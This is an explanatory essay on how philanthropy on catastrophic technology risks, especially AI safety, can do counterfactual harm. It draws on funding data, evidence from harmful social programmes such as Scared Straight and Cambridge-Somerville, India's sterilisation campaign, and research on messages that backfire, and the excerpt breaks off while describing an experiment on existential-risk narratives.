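# How philanthropy on catastrophic technology risks can do harm, and how funders guard against it

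## What makes giving on catastrophic technology risks likely to do harm?

Philanthropy on catastrophic technology risks is giving meant to lower the chance that a powerful technology will kill a sizeable share of humanity or permanently set civilisation back. These donors worry mostly about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They pay for research, policy institutes, training and public campaigns.

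A grant on a catastrophic risk can do more than waste money, because it can leave the problem in worse shape than somebody else would have left it. Some undertakings don't carry this danger. Someone who writes a novel no publisher wants, for example, has lost only the time.

A funder does counterfactual harm when it leaves the world worse than it would have been had the funder not acted. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an essay by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, illustrates this with a first-year medical student who finds an injured pedestrian in a busy street. The student announces that they know first aid and starts treating the victim. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The first aid is better than nothing, but the victim would have been better off without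 the student, because an experienced doctor would have treated them instead.

Whether a grant did harm depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. In the street example, the student sees a bandaged patient but not the ambulance call that was never made. A donor is in much the same position, because grantees report the papers they wrote and the people they trained, and the report can be accurate even if the grant did net harm. 80,000 Hours concedes that the missing call can also do some good, since the ambulance stays free for someone in a worse state.

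Counterfactual harm is a broader idea than backfire. A programme backfires when it has the opposite of its intended effect. The student's first aid didn't backfire, because it did what first aid is meant to do. 80,000 Hours leaves aside sound decisions that turn out badly purely through bad luck, and cases where people solve a problem they should have left alone.

### Fragile fields

80,000 Hours advises its readers to pick important, neglected problems and gain influence over them, but it also points out that each of these makes mistakes more harmful. Setting back work on an important problem does more damage. In a neglected field, a single newcomer can change its direction, and a newcomer with more influence does more harm if he is wrong. Since these are also the usual reasons for entering a field like catastrophic technology risks, mistakes there are likely to be especially harmful.

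A fragile field is a young or disputed one with poor feedback, where one actor's mistake can set everyone back. Global health, by contrast, is enormous, almost everyone accepts it as legitimate, and people who work in it can often count their results. A charity that hands out malaria nets can compare deaths in villages with and without them. If the nets fail, the charity finds out, and the field's reputation survives. 80,000 Hours calls global health relatively safe to work on, though not free of risk. It considers work on extinction risk more dangerous, and policy and strategy for transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) perhaps the most dangerous area it recommends.

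The clearest difference from other philanthropy is that donors get little feedback on whether their grants work. A donor who funds efforts to prevent an engineered pandemic learns almost nothing when none occurs, because in most years there would have been none anyway. The donor can count fellowships and meetings with officials, but these help only if the strategy behind them is right.

Even experienced funders have not always known whether a strategy on AI would reduce risk or increase it. Luke Muehlhauser directs grants on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, which supplies a large share of the money for AI safety. In 2020 he asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure whether speeding up AI would help, because faster economic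 growth can make politics less zero-sum, or hurt, because there would be less time to prepare. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, quotes these questions to explain why the organisation's early grants were cautious. It also describes two papers with opposing findings, both from groups Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research institute RAND, found that the models of the day did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The conditions in the two papers differed somewhat, and AI systems have improved rapidly at virology, but a donor who had read only one of the papers would have thought the question more settled than it was.

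Where results are hard to measure and experts disagree, people tend to judge a field by who is in it, so opponents can attack the field through those people. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, describes a recent case. The Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. The founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, have close ties to the movement. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how much worse an adult's death is than an infant's. The remark came from a 2010 blog post about Amodei's own donations.

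Sensitive information makes a field even more fragile, since a grantee who describes a biological threat in too much detail may help someone carry it out. 80,000 Hours adds that a field is also fragile when things are already going unexpectedly well, because a random shock is then more likely to hurt than to help.

These claims rest on practitioners' judgement. 80,000 Hours offers no count of mistakes by field, and poor feedback would make one very hard to produce. A field's fragility also changes over time. Berger and Oehlsen report that agreement about the worst AI risks has grown, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ranking them alongside nuclear war, and that experiments have begun to show misbehaviour that theorists had only predicted. In those respects, AI safety is less fragile than it was ten years ago. But they also describe a new, well-financed opposition, which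 has the money to look for the field's mistakes.

### Six routes to harm

80,000 Hours sorts unintended harm into six routes, running from the most obvious to the least:

1. Someone with poor judgement or too little expertise takes on a hard project and makes a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen. (The unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead more often as more well-meaning actors can each start it alone, belongs here.)
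2. One actor's failure damages the reputation of everyone who works on the problem, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did to the causes its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he wanted to help.
3. A project that does some good diverts money, staff or attention from another that would have done more.
4. An early choice puts the field on a worse path, and people then find it hard to leave.
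5. An announcement crowds others out, because they stay away from work that someone already appears to be doing.
6. Coordination fails, since every newcomer takes up colleagues' time and a large or shifting group finds it harder to keep its members' trust.

Diversion and crowding out don't show up in a project's own results the way botched work usually does, so a grantee can meet every target while causing both. 80,000 Hours thinks diversion is worse when a project's leaders are unusually good at selling it and when donors can't tell which projects are best. Donors often can't tell this in a field with poor feedback.

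80,000 Hours cites its own history as an example of crowding out. By saying that it would research how to do the most good with a career, it delayed anyone else in effective altruism from starting something similar. It has also heard from several people who decided not to found a local group because one already existed, and the existing group then went quiet. 80,000 Hours takes the opposite error just as seriously, where capable people see a gap but wait for somebody better to fill it.

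80,000 Hours is an example of early lock-in. When it was new, it promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job, especially in finance, to donate much of the income to effective charities. Its staff thought this was a good option but were not confident that it was the best one. It was an easy way to get publicity, though, and they took it. The public came to associate the organisation, and effective altruism as a whole, with earning to give. 80,000 Hours has since said several times that most people should not earn to give, but many people still believe it is the organisation's top recommendation.

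First impressions of an organisation last because most people give it only a moment's attention, so later corrections never reach them. Journalists also draw on earlier coverage, and a stated view attracts recruits who share it and entrench it. Founders choose their first staff and strategy when they know least, and because people hate to fire colleagues or abandon a strategy, a bad choice can continue long after everyone knows it is bad.

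The association became more damaging after the Bankman-Fried scandal, because he had said he was earning to give, which many people already took to be the movement's main advice. This is 80,000 Hours' account of itself. It is believable because it does the organisation no credit, but nobody can say how the movement would have fared with a different first message.

A funder can lock a field in more firmly than a slogan can. Early grants decide which institutes exist and whom they train.

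### The funders and the money

Open Philanthropy made many of those early choices for AI safety. It began work on AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when few philanthropists worked on it. In 2016 its staff put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which felt bold at the time. Since they could not tell which policies would help, they funded academic research, new institutions and training. Many of the grantees disagreed with one another, which Berger and Oehlsen consider a strength. Funding people with different views partly guards against lock-in, because if one view proves wrong, people who hold another are already working in the field, but it doesn't protect against an error they all share.

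Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, formed the organisation, which is now called Coefficient Giving. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). AI safety receives little funding compared with older causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies AI safety and security received $450 million to $750 million in total.

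Donors may soon give far larger sums. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, which Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes as the largest initial public offering in history. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Its 5,300 employees may add much more, and the company matches their gifts of equity, but Pollard notes that many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

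In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it will have more freedom than a conventional charity in how it gives. None of its Anthropic shares will go to lobbying or political giving.

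It is mostly undecided who will receive the money. Anthropic has given one worked example, help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it expects to keep its safety research inside the company. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who mistook professional success for philanthropic wisdom (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

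The nonprofit foundation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds 26% of the company, a stake that Olson valued in October at about $130 billion. All such figures change with the companies' valuations. Anthropic's shares fell below the listing price within four sessions (Duprey, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, 2026) and had recovered to $91.88 by 4 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

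How much donors will actually spend each year is uncertain. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, found her numbers reasonable in a public discussion that July, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* He assumed perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets and a spending rate of around 10% a year, which would be like adding five Gates Foundations, but he called both inputs highly uncertain.

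Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, was more doubtful about the rate. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich went on giving about 1% to 1.5% a year whatever campaigners urged. At that rate, $400 billion yields $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich thought the estimate could also be too low, since donors who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have a reason to spend before then. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the think tank the Center for Global Development, gives a range of $50 billion to $100 billion a year. The top of that range is up to about 25 times what Reich's rate yields, so any single figure used for planning should be treated as tentative.

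Much of this money will go to other causes, and charities in global health and animal welfare are already preparing for their share. But AI safety is such a small field that even a small share would greatly increase its funding. If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.85 billion a year, roughly two and a half to four times what it received in 2024. Even at Reich's rate, 5% would add a quarter or more to the 2024 total.

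A fragile field may not benefit from growing that fast. 80,000 Hours considers rapid growth hard to reverse, since an organisation that has hired too many people can shrink only by firing them. New staff need training and managers, both of which are often scarce, and hiring in a hurry leads to more errors of judgement and breaches of trust. 80,000 Hours suspects that people overrate growth because its benefits are easier to see than its downsides.

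Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that the field was badly underfunded for the size of the risks, and that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. That may be right, but a field can also be short of people who can spend money well, and new money doesn't relieve that shortage. Coefficient Giving made its estimate before the listing, while it was recruiting donors. The estimate describes a field that takes in well under $1 billion a year, so it is weak evidence about the value of a grant once that total has tripled.

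## How do well-meant programmes end up harming people?

Donors who try to prevent catastrophes can't see what would have happened without their grants. Researchers can sometimes estimate this for social programmes by randomly assigning people to join or go without, then comparing the two groups. Some of the clearest evidence that well-meant help can do harm comes from such trials of programmes meant to keep boys out of crime.

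### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme meant to frighten teenagers out of crime. Teenagers who were in trouble, or seemed to be heading for it, visited the prison, and the prisoners described life inside as brutally as they could, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary about the programme, known as Scared Straight, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit.

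More than 30 jurisdictions copied the idea. It sounded tough, it gave prisoners a way to be useful, and a version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant. But the film had no comparison group, so viewers couldn't tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews every trial of these prison visits that assigned young people at random or nearly so. It covers nine trials, all American, dating from 1967 to 1992, with 946 participants. Seven recorded how many in each group reoffended, and in all seven a larger share of the young people who had visited a prison did so. When the results were pooled, the visits multiplied the odds of reoffending by about 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). If 30 out of 100 teenagers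 would have reoffended without a visit, about 42 would reoffend after one.

The trials were small and some had serious flaws. The largest effect came from New Jersey, where 41% of the visitors and 11% of the others committed new offences, but three of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers there didn't follow the random assignment. When Petrosino and colleagues left that trial out, the odds ratio fell to 1.47, which was still statistically significant. Only two of the seven trials showed significant harm on their own, so the evidence is mostly that all seven results were in the direction of harm. The documentary's producer objected that the programme has changed a great deal since the last trial. It may have, but Petrosino and colleagues found no trial of the newer version.

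Nobody knows why the visits do harm. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Impact Myths* proposes that seeing a prison made it less frightening. Petrosino and colleagues first suspected that the harshest presentations provoked the worst behaviour, but one of the largest effects came from a plain tour of a Michigan reformatory with no presentation at all. The trials didn't collect the data needed to settle the question. Evaluators of a similar programme in Oklahoma thought it equally simplistic to believe that a two-hour visit could cause crime or prevent it.

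Evidence of harm dates back to the Michigan trial in 1967, 12 years before the documentary. The state's corrections department found that 43% of the boys who took the tour reoffended, against 17% of those who didn't, but it gave the result little attention in an unpublished internal report. In California, researchers found that police later arrested 81% of the visitors and 67% of those who didn't visit. In response, the authorities ended the evaluation but kept the programme. In 2003, after Petrosino and colleagues had published an earlier version of their review, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to offer prison tours to pupils at risk.

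Testimonials kept the programme running. In an Illinois trial, 17% of those who went on the visits and 12% of those who did not had further contact with the police, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet all the participants, parents and teachers who answered the researchers' surveys supported the visits.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is more troubling than Scared Straight because it is harder to blame on carelessness. Its founder, the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot, did most of what a careful donor would do today. He had read that 80% of the men who left a Massachusetts reformatory went on to reoffend, and he wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble. A foundation named after his late wife provided $500,000 in 1935 dollars, according to Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*. The staff planned for years.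 They sorted 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts into matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Wartime shortages later forced them to cut the 325 pairs to 253.

Each boy in the treatment group had a counsellor, who visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. The counsellors tutored the boys, advised their parents, arranged medical care and sent many of the boys to summer camp, while the other boys got no help from the programme.

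Researchers checked court records in 1948 and found no benefit. Of the 325 boys originally in each group, 96 with counsellors and 92 without had appeared in court. The people involved expected the benefits to appear as the boys grew up, but a second check in 1956 found no significant difference in crime or alcohol abuse.

The harm appeared only in the 1970s, when the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men in middle age. *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) reported that those who had received help did worse on several measures of crime, health and work. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) gives the figures. Equal numbers in each group had a conviction, but among men with a criminal record, 78% of the treatment group had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the control group. Only 29% of the treatment group reported white-collar or professional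 jobs, compared with 43% of the control group. The same share of each group had died, but the men from the treatment group had died an average of six years younger. Yet two-thirds of the treated men who answered McCord's questionnaire said the programme had helped them.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The figures on jobs come from McCord's questionnaire, which fewer than half of the 253 men in each group answered. She compared the groups on many outcomes, and they didn't differ on most of them. Gottfredson noticed that among the boys who stayed in the study after the wartime cuts, the control group had started with a slight advantage on 19 of 20 measures. Welsh and colleagues checked death records up to 2017, by which time most of the men had died, and found no significant difference in how long the two groups had lived. The study is strong evidence that five years of devoted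 help did no lasting good, and moderate evidence that it did harm.

McCord first suggested that the programme had made the boys dependent on help, led them to see themselves as needing it, set them at odds with their families' values, or raised hopes that were later disappointed. She could test these ideas only roughly, and found some support for the last. Years later, she and the psychologist Thomas Dishion proposed that the boys had learned from one another at summer camp, where they could win admiration by bragging about breaking rules. Boys who went to camp once did no worse than their matched partners, but those who went more than once had about ten times their partners' odds of a bad outcome. The counsellors chose who went, though, and may have sent the boys who were already in the most trouble.

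Gottfredson later saw this kind of learning in after-school clubs, where children encouraged each other's talk of misbehaviour, mostly when they had little organised to do. Having more adults present didn't stop it. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, also favours peer influence as the explanation. A planner in 1935 could have imagined it, but Cabot's staff had little research to draw on. Some evaluators now ask for a written account of possible harms before a programme starts.

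### Population control

The closest precedent for philanthropy that tries to prevent a global disaster is the campaign to slow population growth in poor countries. American foundations began to fund it on a large scale in the 1950s, believing they were acting early on a danger that most governments neglected.

John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the oil magnate, was one of the campaign's leading donors and founded the Population Council in 1952. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, people partly attributed population growth to successful public health programmes, many of which the Rockefeller Foundation had supported. By the 1960s, poor harvests and fears about national security had turned concern into alarm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale never came,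 partly because farmers adopted new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice that the Rockefeller and Ford foundations had paid scientists to develop.

The foundations mostly funded research, institutions and persuasion. The Population Council gave grants to universities for research and training, helped the United Nations set up a demographic centre in Bombay, worked with the Ford Foundation on family planning in India, and encouraged magazines to write about population, according to a guide to its archives in Empire ADC, a catalogue of collections in New York State. The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* lists a national population control programme among the conditions attached to Ford's money.

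India had its own reasons to agree. Campaigners in the Indian women's movement had been promoting birth control since before independence, both to develop the country and to free women. The government's first efforts, in the early 1950s, were voluntary, took up 0.03% of the development budget and set no targets for officials.

In June 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and suspended much of Indian democracy. Over the next two years, her government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. It set sterilisation targets, which the states passed down to local officials. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, drove the campaign and had whole neighbourhoods of Delhi bulldozed at the same time, as The New York Sun recounts in *Birth Control*, its review of *Fatal Misconception*, Matthew Connelly's history of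 the population control movement.

Critics hold the foundations partly responsible. Organiser's *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024) contains the charge that Ford and its representative in India, Douglas Ensminger, gave a foreign democracy the tools that Gandhi then abused. Organiser is close to India's Hindu nationalist movement and has no reason to favour American donors. Its headline goes well beyond the evidence, since Ensminger left India in 1970, five years before the emergency. Williams's *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, which draws on the archive of the official inquiry into the emergency, traces the campaign to Gandhi's own drive against poverty, in which her government treated sterilisation as a technical fix.

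But Williams also explains that the government chose that fix because, by 1975, officials already assumed a country had to control its population before it could develop. Foundations had spent two decades helping to establish that belief and training people who held it. The Indian History Collective describes coercion as part of the programme even before the 1975 emergency, so donors had some warning. The fairest conclusion is that the foundations made the campaign more likely without ordering it or carrying it out. It is impossible to say how much more likely, because much of the Indian elite shared their fears about the poor and might have reached the same policy without them.

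Some powerful foreign observers mistook the abuse for progress. Organiser also reports that Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, said India was at last dealing with its population problem. Judged by the number of operations, the campaign did look successful. Indian voters, who knew more about the campaign, voted Gandhi out in 1977. The Ford Foundation did not rebuild its population work around reproductive health and women's rights until the 1990s, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

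### Why the planners missed the harm

In a 1936 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton named five reasons why deliberate action has unanticipated consequences. People may not know enough to foresee what will happen. They may reason badly, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want one result so urgently that they don't consider any others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act because their values demand it, whatever the consequences. A public prediction may also change how people behave, which can stop it from coming true.

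Ignorance best explains the harm done by Cambridge-Somerville, whose planners were patient and careful. Scared Straight was mostly an error. Its supporters trusted common sense about fear and a film that had no comparison group. Values then helped it survive, because some people defended the visits as good for the prisoners. The sterilisation campaign is the clearest case of urgency, because officials had a target and a deadline that gave them reason to count operations but not to check whether patients had consented.

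Merton's fifth cause, that a public prediction can change behaviour and so keep itself from coming true, makes the famine forecasts hard to judge. Someone who believed them can argue that the warnings worked because they prompted governments to invest in crops and contraception. That argument has some force, but a forecaster who was simply wrong could make it too. Any donor who warns of a catastrophe that does not happen will face the same difficulty.

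Urgency therefore can't be the whole explanation, because Cabot's staff were in no hurry. In all three cases, more or less, someone other than the people affected decided what counted as success, and those in charge kept believing in the programme with poor evidence, or none, that it worked. Asking the participants wouldn't always have revealed the harm, because the men from Cambridge and Somerville were grateful, and so were the families of the teenagers who toured prisons. In India, a few honest interviews would have quickly exposed harm that a funder looking only at output would have missed.

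Evaluators catch harm when they look beyond the intended result. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy describes evaluations of small loans to women in India. The evaluators found that the women's incomes rose, but they also asked about life at home and learned that some husbands had taken control of the money and that women reported more violence.

### How often programmes do harm

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often programmes fail, because people retell them. 80,000 Hours, for example, calls Scared Straight its "go-to example" of a harmful programme. Estimating the true rate requires counting failures across a large set of evaluations. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) does this for crime prevention, using 15 systematic reviews that covered 574 studies of programmes aimed at individuals, with 645 separate results.

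| Effect on crime | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly beneficial | 232 | 36.0% |
| No significant effect | 391 | 60.6% |
| Significantly harmful | 22 | 3.4% |

Each of the 22 harmful results came from a different study, so about one study in 26 had one. A programme was far more likely to achieve nothing than to do measurable harm. Scared Straight had the worst record, with two harmful results out of seven. None of the 20 studies of mentoring, the approach closest to Cabot's, found significant harm. The two best-known cases are unusual, and Cambridge-Somerville is no reason to think mentoring in general is dangerous.

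Some of the 22 harmful results may be due to chance. By the usual statistical standard, about one in 40 programmes with no effect will look significantly harmful by chance. If none of the programmes behind the 413 results that weren't beneficial had any effect, about ten of those results would still look harmful. Ten of the studies that Welsh and Rocque counted as harmful also reported good or neutral results on other outcomes.

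There are stronger reasons to think that the count is too low. Small trials miss real harm. The table lists five of the seven Scared Straight trials as having no significant effect, although the seven together point to harm. Evaluators also tend to stop after six or 12 months, and anyone judging Cambridge-Somerville in 1948 or 1956 would have called it harmless. Harmful results are also harder to find, since 15 of the 22 came from dissertations and government reports that no journal had published. The count also leaves out the many programmes that nobody evaluates.

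Welsh and Rocque's figures also cast some doubt on peer influence as a general explanation. Of the 19 harmful programmes they could classify, 14 brought people together in groups, which fits the theory, but five worked with adults one at a time.

A donor working on pandemics or AI can't simply apply the figure of one in 26. It comes from crime prevention, where researchers can set up a control group and count arrests, and officials can close a programme that fails. It also gives every programme the same weight. One of the 22 harmful studies looked at a South Carolina boot camp, with a sample of 164 men, and a policy that sterilised millions of people would also have counted only once.

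## When does raising a problem's profile backfire with the public?

Donors worried about AI used to focus mostly on elites, but campaigners now also pay popular video makers to reach the public. Over the past decade, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that AI might cause human extinction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, got just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

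Most viewers of such a video probably take no action, but publicity can do harm in at least two ways. A message that many people behave badly may make the behaviour seem normal, so that more people take it up. And when publicity goes beyond the evidence, the cause can lose credibility. Researchers have tested the first effect in experiments, while the evidence on the second is historical and much harder to interpret.

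### Making bad behaviour look normal

Some visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona steal fossilised wood, mostly one small piece at a time. The park's signs used to say that these thefts came to 14 tons a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) argued in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* that such signs are counterproductive. People take cues both from what others approve of and from what others do. Officials who lament how much wood visitors steal mean to express disapproval, but they also tell each visitor that stealing is common.

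The researchers placed marked pieces of wood along three paths on weekends over five weeks and rotated four signs at the entrances. About 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it. Every two hours, a researcher counted the missing pieces and changed the sign.

| What the sign told visitors | Marked pieces stolen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
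| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |

The sign about past thefts did significantly worse than the other three combined, and the blunt request not to take wood did significantly better. But the whole result rests on 55 stolen pieces, and one visitor could have taken several. The difference between telling people that many visitors steal and telling them that most don't could easily be chance. The experiment shows that some warnings work much better than others, but it can't show that a warning backfired, because the researchers put a sign on every path and so couldn't compare the worst sign with no sign at all.

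The park kept its old signs anyway, because visitors had told rangers in interviews that hearing about the size of the problem would make them less likely to steal. Officials trusted these answers, much as supporters of Scared Straight trusted the families who praised it.

*The Curse of Good Intentions* (Cheeseman and Peiffer, 2021) reports a test in Lagos, Nigeria, that was better because some participants saw no message. Donors and charities have spent millions of dollars urging citizens to condemn corruption, on the theory that people who know more about it will tolerate it less. The researchers recruited a representative sample of residents, 1,200 of whom played a game for real money in their own homes. Each player had $5 and believed that a stranger elsewhere in the city had $5 too. Players could either keep their $5 or pay a bribe of $1.50 to take the stranger's money, which left them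 with $8.50 and the stranger with nothing. The stranger didn't exist, as the researchers explained afterwards. Before the game, five groups of about 200 people each read a paragraph about corruption or the fight against it, and a sixth group read nothing.

Among people who read no message, 41% paid the bribe, compared with 48% across the five groups that read one. The message that corruption is widespread raised the probability of paying by 13 percentage points. A message about religious leaders condemning corruption raised it by 10 points, though that result was significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). The other three messages, about the state government's successes, local efforts against corruption and the theft of people's taxes, made no significant difference overall.

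The harm was concentrated among the 57% of people who already thought corruption was extremely common. In that group, four of the five messages increased bribery, by roughly 12 to 20 points. Among everyone else, no message increased bribery, and the one about taxes cut it by 15 points. The pessimists probably overestimated the problem. Nearly all of them said most people they knew had paid a bribe, but surveys consistently find that only a minority of Nigerians pay one in a given year.

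Reading a message didn't change people's estimates of how common corruption was. It seems to have reminded them of a belief they already held. Researchers at SOC ACE (2024), a programme that studies organised crime and corruption, suggest that such messages might do harm because people may conclude that the behaviour is acceptable or that the problem is too big to solve. We can't tell from the game which explanation is right. The game was also simpler than real life, since the bribe always worked and nobody risked getting caught. But Cheeseman and Peiffer report a similar result from an earlier experiment in Costa Rica with more than 4,000 people, in which those who read that more and more Costa Ricans were engaging in corruption became more likely to say they would bribe a police officer.

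Visitors to a park can steal wood, and residents of Lagos can pay bribes, but hardly anyone who watches a video about AI can train a dangerous model. A campaign that says every company is cutting corners on safety is therefore unlikely to lead the general public to do the same. Engineers, executives and officials who hear it might decide that caution is pointless if nobody else is cautious, though this is an extrapolation from theft and bribery. The feeling that a problem is too big to solve could spread more widely, because anyone can give up on writing to a politician.

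### Publicity that outruns the evidence

In 1983, five American scientists, among them the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block so much sunlight after a nuclear war that temperatures inland would fall to between −15°C and −25°C, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. Foundations helped pay for a conference in Washington that launched the findings on 31 October, the day after Sagan described them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country. *Science* published the paper almost eight weeks later. The scientists had presented the work for scrutiny at a closed meeting of colleagues that spring, but most other scientists couldn't read the calculations until after millions of people had read the conclusion.

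The first model was crude and left out the oceans, which store a lot of heat. In 1986, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a fuller model and found much milder cooling, which people called "nuclear autumn". They still thought the effects could be serious, even for countries far from the fighting, but critics treated the revision as proof that the original warning had been political. The dispute continues. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and again found winter-like cooling after a full-scale war. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had estimated.

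Mikhail Gorbachev had plenty of reasons to want disarmament, but he later said that the work on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek it. The 1983 launch was therefore not a failure, but the publicity made the theory easy to attack. Because the public had first heard the most frightening version, a smaller estimate looked like a refutation, even though it was also alarming. A launch that gave a range of outcomes would have been duller, but it would have given critics less to attack.

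A young field can also lose the goodwill of the scientists it needs. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes two fields that may have done so. One is cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Only about 250 people had undergone it when he wrote, half a century after it began. The other is molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build almost anything, atom by atom, with tiny machines.

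Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of scientists in the closest fields, cryobiology and chemistry respectively. Those scientists resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly assumed that the attention had brought in a lot of money. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had created the field of molecular nanotechnology, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

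Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this changed the outcome. Perhaps neither idea is feasible, in which case more courtesy toward experts wouldn't have helped. His study also includes an apparent counterexample. Friedrich Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, his case for economic liberalism, in 1944. *Reader's Digest* brought an abridged version to a mass audience in 1945, two years before Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, where he and his allies developed their ideas. Those ideas still came to dominate economic policy in the United States and Britain by the 1980s. But Hayek was already a respected economist, and big businesses had good reason to pay to spread his views. Going public early may matter less than whether a field's advocates have insulted the experts they will need later.

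### Do warnings harden or distract people?

Both kinds of harm can occur even though people don't generally become more convinced of their views when they hear something unwelcome. The idea that they do became popular after 2010, when the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives who read a correction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. A 2019 paper by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported tests of corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections made people believe the falsehood more strongly.

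This doesn't conflict with the result from Lagos, because the players there accepted the message that corruption is widespread and acted accordingly. Wood and Porter's finding suggests that when a campaign has overstated a risk, issuing a correction won't usually make matters worse. Getting people to notice the correction is harder, as 80,000 Hours found when it tried to shed its association with earning to give.

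Critics of AI safety campaigns worry instead that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, that May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing.

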